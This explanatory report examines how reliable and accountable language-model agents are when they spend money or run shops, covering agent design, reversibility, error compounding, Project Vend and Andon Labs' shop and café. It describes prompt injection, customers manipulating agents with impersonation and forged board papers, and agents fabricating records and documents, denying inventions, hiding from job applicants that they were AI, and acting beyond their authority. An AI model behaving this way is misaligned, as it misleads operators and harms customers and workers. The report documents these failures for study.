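# Reliability and accountability of language-model agents that spend money and manage physical assets

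## What does it mean to let a language model spend money or run equipment?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that also uses software tools to take actions, over many steps, towards a goal that a person or firm has given it. Agents now buy goods, set prices, order stock, manage shop staff and operate some equipment, with real money at stake. An agent's error can take effect before anybody has seen it, whereas an error in a chatbot's answer does harm only when somebody acts on it.

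### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs to ask a person. A language model can only produce text, so to buy something it writes a short structured request (in effect "place order, item 4471, quantity 1, saved card"), which an ordinary program around the model reads and carries out. Functions that the model can call in this way are known as tools, and they can include a search engine, an email account, a shop's checkout or a thermostat. The agent's tools and the requests that the surrounding program accepts therefore determine what the agent can spend or switch on.

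A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. The window has to hold instructions, conversation, web pages and the results of earlier actions. One purchase usually fits, but months of running a shop produce too much text, so the agent writes notes to a file and reads them later. It loses any facts it leaves out of the notes, and a wrong stock figure in them will distort every order that depends on it. The ability to keep to goals, facts and rules over days or months of such work is called long-horizon coherence.

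Engineers call the prompts, tools, memory and procedures around a model its scaffold, or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that every test of an agent tests the scaffold and the model together. A better bookkeeping tool may therefore improve results with no change to the model. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), scaffolds also encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

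### Three kinds of delegation

Suppose a parent tells a shopping agent to buy a bicycle helmet for a six-year-old, for under $40, to arrive by Saturday. In this example of buying for a person, the task is small and ends within the hour, and the parent can look at the result. The parent is the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. The operator is the company that offers the shopping service. It deploys the agent, sets its limits and can stop it. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and it may have no contact with the parent.

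Running a business is a more open-ended assignment. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, for example, a model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The goal of making a profit has no end point at which somebody can check the work, and customers and suppliers, who have their own interests, write to the agent all day. A firm that uses an agent to run its own shop is both principal and operator.

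As an example of operating equipment, a warehouse firm might let an agent adjust the temperature of a frozen-food store to save on electricity. The commands are few and simple, but their effects are physical and continue for hours while nobody watches.

### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

The parent's instruction already has gaps. It gives no head size, and it is unclear whether the $40 includes postage. If the agent guesses wrong, the parent can correct it in a second message at no cost, provided the parent notices before the agent acts.

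The agent then searches. It may rely on an outdated price or supply a detail that no page contains. It may also encounter a prompt injection, which is text that somebody has placed in a product page, email or other material the agent reads, and that the agent follows as an instruction. For example, a seller could hide a line on a product page telling shopping agents to disregard all other brands. The attack can work because the model receives the parent's request and the seller's page as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks whose instructions to follow. Reading changes nothing in the world, so the agent can discard a bad search and start again. However, it cannot undo a disclosure, such as typing the child's name and address into a seller's form.

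When choosing a product, the agent can make other errors, such as picking a helmet that is the wrong size, lacks a safety certificate or can't be returned. It can still change its choice freely. When filling the basket, it may add two helmets instead of one, leave an old address in place or accept an insurance policy that the shop ticked in advance, but it can still empty the basket.

Authorisation is the last point at which an action can be stopped without loss. Existing payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, an assumption that the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) aims to replace. AP2 lets users authorise purchases in two ways. The first is an approval step, where the agent must wait for the user to accept the finished basket. The second is to set conditions in advance and let the agent buy in the user's absence, as in AP2's example of shoes to buy once their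 price falls below $100. Both leave a mandate, which is a record, usually signed cryptographically, of what the user has authorised. Approval steps fail when people click without reading, and advance conditions fail when they allow purchases that nobody had in mind. For example, an agent told to buy a helmet for under $40 could buy a $39 toy helmet.

When the agent pays, the shop's payment processor sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the parent's card. The bank accepts the request, declines it or demands further proof of identity. If the bank's reply is lost, the agent may try again and pay twice. Once a payment has been made, the parent needs somebody else's cooperation to recover the money.

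The helmet can still arrive late or in the wrong colour. The parent can return it, but a return doesn't help if the helmet was needed for a ride on Saturday and arrived on Monday.

The last stage is a dispute, in which the parent asks the shop for a refund and, if it refuses, asks the card issuer for a chargeback. A chargeback reverses the card payment, usually at the merchant's expense, so it moves the loss to somebody else without removing it. It may also be hard to say who is at fault, because the parent did authorise an agent, the agent did order that helmet, and the shop did deliver what the order specified. AP2 lists the user who delegated the task, the developer of the shopping agent, the merchant and the payment network as parties who could be to blame, and treats the choice among them as an open problem.

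### What counts as undoing

Engineers distinguish between restoring the earlier state and compensating for the change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the principal can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A draft shopping list in the agent's own notes meets all three. A basket on a shop's website comes close, since the shop's computer has recorded it but usually nobody has acted on it. A payment meets only the first. The bank has a record of the earlier balance, but the parent cannot pull the money back alone, and the shop may already have packed the parcel.

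A refund is therefore compensation, and how much of the loss it repairs varies. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through ordinary screens, goes further and classes completed financial settlement as irreversible, along with deleted archives and physical effects. That is too strict for a $40 helmet from a shop with a good returns policy, but about right for money sent to a fraudster who has disappeared. Even a buyer who gets a full refund may have paid return postage and lost days. Waghmare and Sufi point out more generally that having a refund function does not show that it contains all the consequences.

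*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which software can always roll back by removing the latest text, from the state of the world, which it can roll back only in part. Confusing the two can be expensive, because an agent restored to the moment before it paid has no record of the payment and may well pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that rollback of any kind is the rarest capability, and that reversing an outside effect such as a payment is rarer still.

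### One command to a machine

Electricity will be expensive this evening, so the warehouse agent decides to let the frozen store warm from −22 °C to −18 °C for a few hours. It reads the current temperature, perhaps from a faulty sensor or one in a different room. It then sends the controller a new target but omits the minus sign. The controller accepts 18 °C, the compressor stops, and the air slowly warms. The agent may catch the mistake if it checks the thermometer after ten minutes, but not if it only reads back the setting, which will match the 18 °C it sent.

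Restoring the setting takes a second, but thawed fish cannot be restored. The same wrong command may do almost no damage after ten minutes and ruin the whole stock after a weekend, so whether an equipment mistake is reversible depends largely on how soon somebody notices it. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can reverse the warming, which is why engineers put a barrier in front of the action. An interlock is a device or fixed program that blocks a dangerous action whatever the controlling software commands. Here it could be a simple circuit that restarts the compressor whenever the store's temperature rises above −15 °C.

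### Capability, reliability and accountability

An agent is capable of buying a helmet if it can do so at all, and reliable if it does so every time. Demonstrations and most published scores, which are average success rates, show capability. The agent's own report is weak evidence of either. Anthropic notes that a booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

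An average also hides the pattern of the failures. Of two agents that each succeed on 90% of purchases, one may fail whenever a shop uses European sizes, and the other at random. The operator of the first can send those orders to a human. The operator of the second has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making to split reliability into four properties:

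- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions;
- robustness, or whether it copes when a shop rearranges its pages or a payment service times out;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence tells the user when it is likely to fail;
- safety, which they use narrowly for how often it breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are.

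They deliberately keep safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have a good average score. For systems that act on the outside world, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, which mean roughly whether people can repair the damage and whether they can keep the system under control.

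Accountability concerns which people or firms must explain what happened, pay for any harm, and put it right. An agent cannot compensate anyone because it has no money of its own. Making the agent more reliable does not determine who is accountable, since even a very reliable agent can make a ruinous purchase for which every party blames another. An error-prone agent can still be tolerable if its operator promises to refund every mistake.

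### How errors add up

Suppose the helmet purchase takes twelve steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all twelve go right is 0.99^12, or about 89%, so about one purchase in nine goes wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, then *t* steps all succeed with probability *p*^*t*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to show that an agent can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with a given chance of success *s*. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks.

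The same multiplication applies to repeats of a whole task. If a purchase succeeds 90% of the time, it succeeds eight times running about 43% of the time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, named this measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, testers run each task several times and calculate the share of groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. Four runs with three successes contain six possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in three of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. The older measure pass@k gives the chance that at least one attempt in *k* succeeds. It suits a programmer, who can throw away failed drafts, but not a shopper, who may receive another unwanted item after every failed attempt. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software requests, likewise argues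 that an agent whose actions have side effects cannot retry without consequences.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent, like separate throws of a die. The formula for steps also assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. These assumptions are often wrong for agents, so the actual failure rate can be higher or lower than the calculated one.

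Errors cluster by task. If an agent always gets nine of ten kinds of purchase right and always gets the tenth wrong, its average success rate is 90%, and so is its pass^8, the chance that eight attempts at the same task all succeed. If every kind of purchase succeeded 90% of the time, pass^8 would be 43%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) works out the mathematics of such mixtures, in which agreement between repeated runs provides information that the average does not. But pass^k can be used to predict the results of new attempts only if attempts at each task are independent and the set-up stays fixed, as *Bank-World* (2026) explains for banking tasks, so a new version of the model or a redesigned shop page would invalidate the prediction.

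Within a single run, one mistake can cause others. If an agent copies an address wrongly into its notes, every later order will go to the wrong place. Sinha and colleagues also describe an effect called self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err when its context already contains its own errors. In their tests, models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect. An agent may also correct a mistake, for example by noticing that the basket holds two helmets and removing one, and an agent that has understood a shop's website at step three will probably still understand it at step ten. For long chains, *APIFlow-Bench* rejects the assumption that the risk of failure is the same at every step. A longer task gives the agent more chances to meet the particular obstacle that it cannot get past.

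Errors can also affect many customers at once, a danger Anthropic raises for businesses whose agents run on similar models. If a thousand agents each make a costly mistake on one day in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, about ten occur each day and an insurer can budget for them. If the agents all share a model and the same change to a popular checkout page causes every one of them to make a mistake, the insurer receives no claims for ninety-nine days and then a thousand on the same day.

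## How did agents do at running vending machines for real customers?

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, let Claude models run small shops in Anthropic's offices. The project lost money in its first phase, but newer models and better tools made loss-making weeks rare in the second. People still managed to trick the agent, and humans still had to complete its purchases and get it out of bad deals.

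### How the shops worked

The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The shop was a small refrigerator in the San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. It had no lock, so customers took what they wanted and paid by phone.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the nickname Claudius. It was told that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was also told that each slot held about ten items and warned not to order far more than would fit. The agent could search the web, change the checkout prices, keep notes, and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its email tool could not send real emails. Instead, Andon Labs' staff played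 the wholesaler without telling the agent. *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, describes routing supplier messages through humans as a precaution. People also bought the goods the agent chose, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee.

Anthropic reported on the second phase in December 2025. It had replaced Claudius's model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had opened a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. It rewrote Claudius's instructions and gave it more tools, but did not train the model to run a shop or add defences against manipulation. It also added two more agents, one as chief executive and one to design and sell custom clothing. Claudius still had no payment interface, so it had to consult a human before buying anything.

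Andon Labs also ran machines for other companies. Its *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Six models ran them, more than 500 people used them, and total sales passed $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. The two records probably overlap, since both include a business called "Vendings and Stuff" with an agent as its chief executive, so neither independently confirms the other.

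### Errors from missing information

Claudius's most expensive mistake in the first phase was selling tungsten cubes at a loss. An employee jokingly asked it to stock one, a novelty that is much heavier than it looks, and colleagues soon wanted their own. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost, then bought a large batch. Lewis-Kraus reports that its net worth fell by 17% on a single day in April. The original stock system did not let Claudius look up what it had paid for an item, so it could not easily notice the loss from its records.

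In the second phase, the stock system always showed the purchase cost. Anthropic also gave the agent a web browser for comparing suppliers and let it send payment links, so it could collect the money before ordering a special item. Anthropic required the agent to check a requested product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Quoted prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this required check among its most effective changes and compares it to the checklists that stop human employees from repeating old mistakes.

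These changes largely stopped the agent from selling below cost to customers who dealt with it in good faith. The clothing agent even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, though Andon Labs had made this much easier by buying a laser etching machine to engrave them with logos.

Missing information also exposed the shops to impersonation. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, the agent saw only the display names of Slack users. Some customers created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received a laptop, because a human had to place the final order. A unique account number beside each name would have revealed this trick, whatever model was running the shop.

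Other mistakes happened when the agent had all the facts it needed. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online in the United States, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit. These look like failures of commercial judgement that better records might not prevent. Anthropic's second report describes more reasonable pricing in general but does not cover whether the agent became better at spotting opportunities.

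### Forgetting and invention

One employee questioned why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up about 99% of its customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A decision would last only if the agent wrote it in its notes and later checked them. Anthropic said that learning and memory were substantial problems in the first phase.

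The agent also made up missing details. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account on Venmo, an American payment app. An error like this can cost a shop money even if its customers are honest.

A longer episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

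The episode ended after Claudius made up a meeting with security staff. It wrote in its notes that they had told it somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or why it ended. Claudius had been misled in some ways, for example by being told that it was using email when it was using Slack, but nobody has shown that this caused the episode.

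Models from other developers also made things up. Andon Labs asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it dealt with Amazon. The agent described a nonexistent program that filled a basket and left the final click to a human. When questioned further, it gave the program's name and a list of its inputs. After an employee threatened to replace its model or shut it down, the agent offered to stop using the program but never admitted inventing it.

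Another agent, running on OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b model, invented a pricing team of four named people. When an Andon Labs employee asked the same model for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which did not exist, it gave an inspection date, a list of findings and a false link, and claimed to have emailed a copy. It had already written in its reasoning that it had no such file and could not send email. An operator who relied on the answer would have believed that someone had checked the machine's wiring. Andon Labs attributes most false statements to lost context or a failure to check. It found that in nearly all the cases that resembled deliberate deception, the agent made something up to satisfy the person asking.

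In the second phase, Claudius could also check facts against customer records and reminders, and it completed ordinary orders more reliably. But Anthropic did not publish counts of its false statements before and after the change, so the size of any improvement in accuracy is unknown. A later test suggests that the problem returns when an agent has many orders to track. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Given dozens of requests at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time.

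### Discounts for anyone who asked

Customers could often lower Claudius's prices just by asking. The agent handed out discount codes, let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Employees also made up codes, and one of them got 100% off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said an employee cost the shop $200 by falsely telling Claudius that it had already promised a discount. The agent's poor memory made its readiness to agree more expensive, since it could not confidently contradict a customer about the past.

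Anthropic suspects the cause is the model's training as a helpful assistant, which rewards doing what a user asks. The same agent refused requests for drugs, medieval weapons and instructions for making harmful substances, but it seems to have treated a request for a cheaper snack as an ordinary chance to help.

During a "Happy Hour" at one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer whom the report calls Ben proposed to buy a thousand of these credits for $1,000. The agent first understood this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. When Ben told it to do the maths correctly, it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit, so the shop owed him about $49,000 in goods and had received no money.

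During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against $40 of revenue. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. This avoided the losses, but a shop with binding contracts and automatic purchasing might not have been able to avoid them. At a customer's request, the agent was also adding scores for trust and business sense to every message, and Andon Labs thought it was paying more attention to these scores than to profit.

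Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could counteract a run of exploitative requests. In the second phase of Project Vend, better prompts reduced unwise discounts. Both remedies change the text that the model reads, but customers can add to that text too, so a persistent customer may be able to undo them.

### A chief executive with the same weaknesses

Anthropic also tried to curb the discounts by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. Seymour Cash set sales targets and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and never to price anything below a 50% margin.

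Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. However, Seymour approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused it. It refused more than 100 requests, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These gave up the whole price rather than part of it, so more expensive concessions had replaced some of the discounts. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, for instance if an order had failed to arrive, and Anthropic does not report the total cost of the refunds and credits. It nevertheless concluded that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

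Anthropic attributes many of the weaknesses Seymour and Claudius shared to their running on the same underlying model. Seymour's role as chief executive gave it different instructions but not different training. If that training inclines Claudius to accept a customer's hard-luck story, Seymour is likely to accept it too, and if the model doesn't recognize that a proposed deal is illegal, neither agent will warn about it.

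A second check is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose a shopkeeper proposes a bad discount in 10% of conversations. If a supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the shopkeeper's and it misses one in ten of these discounts, 1% of conversations end in a bad discount. If the same stories mislead both, the figure stays close to 10%. Seymour's refusals show its different instructions had some effect. Anthropic did not try a supervisor built on a different model, so the trial doesn't show how much of the problem came from the shopkeeper and supervisor sharing one.

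Two agents could also make each other worse. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs saw similar escalation in its own multi-agent deployment, where agents' messages to each other were consistently wordier and less professional than their messages to customers. In one case, when Andon Labs' staff, who handled refunds by hand, did not respond for about half an hour, the chief executive agent wrote page after page about a "nuclear payment" crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs warns that in extreme cases agents in this state stop using their tools efficiently.

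The clothing agent, nicknamed Clothius, was more successful, and many of its custom products made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks it did better partly because the agents had clearly separate jobs, with Clothius making custom goods while Claudius concentrated on food and drink.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were growing tired of playing tricks on the shop, so the company gave Claudius to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested the set-ups from both phases. *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, an article by Wilkins on the technology site Futurism, reports that the agent started with $1,000. Humans approved its orders at first, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time on its own.

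Claudius at first refused unreasonable requests, and told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. It became easier to persuade after about 70 journalists gained access to the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with the agent and persuaded it to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another staff member then convinced it that charging for goods at all broke the newspaper's policy, and prices soon dropped to zero. The agent also ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had refused. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, and Wilkins does not explain who allowed the order.

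Seymour ended the free promotion. Long responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's powers and halted all profit-making sales. Seymour resisted at first, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. Neither agent appears to have had a way to verify the documents with anyone outside the conversation.

The newspaper ended the trial after three weeks, with Claudius about $1,000 in debt. If that was the closing balance, the business had lost about $2,000, including its starting money. Graham still described the result as enormous progress. The reporters' success shows that the second phase had not solved the problem of persuasion. An early refusal was weak evidence that the agent would still refuse after a hundred more messages, or after somebody claimed authority over it.

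### Law and authority

In the second phase, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions from a supplier in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price in cash. According to Anthropic, the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans contracts of this kind. Both agents were ready to go ahead, but Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee mentioned the law.

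Claudius could have searched the web for the rules on such contracts, but the procedures Anthropic describes covered prices and delivery times, not whether a deal was legal. Human shopkeepers also break obscure laws without knowing it, but a person would probably hesitate before offering a customer what amounts to a bet on the price of onions.

After an employee reported seeing people take goods without paying, the agent proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it had no way of identifying them. It then tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected, the agent replied that the appointment would need the chief executive's approval. It had no authority to hire anyone, even at a lawful wage.

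Claudius made other mistakes about authority. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the claim, confused choosing a name with choosing a leader, and announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the chief executive. The project's overseers had to retake control. At one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman.

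None of the changes in the second phase dealt with legal knowledge or limits on authority. Colleagues prevented the harm by noticing it in time. Human review also stopped an email in which one of Andon Labs' agents asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms on behalf of a customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget.

### How much the trial can establish

Nobody ran the same refrigerator with a human shopkeeper for comparison. Anthropic also did not test the old model with the new tools, or the new model with the old ones, so the improvement in the second phase could have come from the better model, the purchase costs, the compulsory checks, the extra products or some combination. Anthropic acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated, because it kept changing the set-up throughout. The newspaper trial used the set-ups from both phases, which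 might have allowed a comparison, but Anthropic's account does not give separate results for the two.

Anthropic also attributes part of the improvement to its employees eventually growing tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Fewer attempts would have reduced the losses even if the agent had remained just as easy to persuade. A fair comparison would need both the number of attempts and the number of successes, and Anthropic published neither.

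It is also unclear how well office workers represent the public. Most shops do not have customers who study language models for a living and try to outwit the shopkeeper. At every Andon Labs site, people tried to fool the agent several times on most days, which the company acknowledges may make the results less realistic. On the other hand, Anthropic's employees played their tricks for fun, and some of them warned the agent when it was about to make a mistake. A thief would have had no reason to give such warnings and could have repeated a trick that worked.

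The profits also depended on people, who stocked the shelves, completed the purchases and dealt with disputes that the agents could not settle. Anthropic does not say whether its profit figures include the cost of running the models or of the staff time spent intervening. Each shop also ran only once, under changing conditions, so the trial cannot be used to estimate pass^k, the chance that an agent would succeed in all of k attempts.

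Andon Labs now describes the results much more favourably. Lichtenberg reports that its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune at a conference in June 2026 that the office machine had run so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". Petersson also doubted that humans could do much better. His company builds these agents, and the article includes no accounts to support his claim. His timing is also hard to reconcile with two earlier reports: Andon Labs found no meaningful profit at any machine in August 2025, and Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the business still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

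The agents may well have improved since then. When a Fortune editor gave Vendo a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff, it rejected the request, whereas the agents in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom had accepted forged board papers. But a single forged letter is a much easier test than the 140 messages Long exchanged with Claudius before it first gave everything away.

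## How did agents do at running a shop and a café with human staff?

In April 2026 Andon Labs, which had supplied the vending machines for Project Vend, opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put an agent in charge of each. The agents hired staff, found suppliers and kept both places running. They also forgot rules and deadlines and ordered goods that nobody could use, and both businesses were still losing money in September, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. Andon Labs remained the legal employer, and its people stepped in when the shop's agent failed to deal with a worker who was late for most shifts.

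### What the agent controlled at Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in the upscale Cow Hollow district, at $7,500 a month, and obtained the permits. It then gave Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It found contractors on Yelp and recruited through job sites, according to the news site Observer. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras and messages the staff on Slack.

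In *On Running a Real Business*, published thirteen days after the opening, the agent Luna replied to sceptics on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. According to the post, Luna had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell local artists' work on consignment and changed employees' shifts, all without human approval. It asked "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. One sceptic had wanted logs that would separate the human decisions from the agent's, but the post gave only examples, which are weak evidence because the agent was describing its own work.

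The lease, the card and the employment contracts belong to Andon Labs, so the company bears the losses, although the post also claimed that Luna owned the outcomes, including any failure of the shop.

### Stock, shifts and job interviews

Luna bought too many kinds of scented candle. A New York Times reporter, quoted in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, found candles of every shape and size, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and empty front windows with no sign outside. The shop's T-shirts sold out, and Luna's creators call it fairly decent at managing stock. But the founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales.

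Luna made scheduling mistakes from the start. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that later that month, Luna decided on a whim not to staff a busy weekend as planned, then reversed the decision after talking to the team. Workers may lose a day's income when a shift is cancelled, and Andon Labs' staff had to work out how to pay people for shifts that Luna cancelled unexpectedly.

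The agent also negotiated pay, offering Felix Johnson, the store lead, $21 an hour and agreeing to $24 after he bargained. According to an SFist headline of 21 April, linked in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), Luna was paying female employees less. With so few staff, one person's successful bargaining could produce such a gap, but an employer that pays more to those who bargain can end up paying unequally without intending to.

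Some applicants did not know that an AI was interviewing them. Luna held interviews by phone and did not always disclose that it was an AI, in some cases by choice, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund told Observer. Luna told an Andon Labs employee that saying so at the start would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones. In Project Vend, most false statements came from agents that were usually filling a gap in their records or trying to please whoever was asking, whereas Luna's stated reason for this omission was commercial. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but better memory alone would not fix this kind of problem.

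### The shop's finances

Nobody has published full accounts for Andon Market. The figures that have come out, mostly from its founders or from Luna, look like this:

| Date (2026) | Reported result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | About $15,000 spent on stock, $2,000 in sales | Good Morning America |
| 23 April | Loss so far of around $13,000 | Accounting Today |
| May | Monthly costs of about $14,300, revenue of $6,000 to $8,000 | Observer |
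| Mid-August | Sales, but no profit | Stan |
| September | Still losing money | iXBT |

The date of the second figure, a $13,000 loss, comes from Bloomberg Law, which carried the same article. The figure equals $15,000 of stock minus $2,000 in sales, so it may leave out rent and wages and understate the loss. If it was calculated this way, it also counts unsold candles as worthless, which would overstate the loss.

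Luna's estimates for May may also be incomplete. Rent makes up $7,500 of the $14,300 in monthly costs. Two full-time workers at $21 an hour would cost about $7,300, so rent and wages alone would exceed the total. Either the staff worked shorter hours or the estimate left something out. Even if the estimate is correct, it implies a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. A budget of $100,000 would cover such losses for 12 to 16 months, but the lease runs for 36.

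Luna had calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, but revenue in May was roughly $200 to $270 a day. Soon after the opening, Luna had forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. More than four months later, the shop still had not made a profit. An operator who had relied on the forecast to decide how much to invest would have been misled.

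A human manager might have lost money too. The founders chose an expensive site and never expected the shop to be lucrative, and there was no human-run shop started at the same time with the same budget for comparison. Backlund thinks Luna can do each task separately (buy stock, set reasonable prices, find people to run the shop) but may lack a strategic ability needed to make a profit. The figures fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the rent being too high for any small gift shop to cover.

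### The Stockholm café

Mona, the agent at Andon Café, runs on Google's Gemini. After Andon Labs sent it the lease, it made a prioritized list of tasks, including registering the food business and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Within days it had advertised jobs and begun to reject candidates with too little experience of speciality coffee. It hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) also credits it with two inventive sales. A customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 for 300 vouchers, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

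Ordering supplies was harder. In the first week Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the café's fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, according to Andon Labs (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

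These purchases made some sense, since canned tomatoes keep longer and cafés normally buy eggs. But Mona had no direct experience of the kitchen and apparently did not check the orders against a list of its equipment and menu. A compulsory check before each order, like the one Anthropic required before quotes in Project Vend, might have prevented the egg order, but it would not have helped with timing. Mona missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to use an expensive grocery delivery service. One of these deliveries came at five in the morning, so a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

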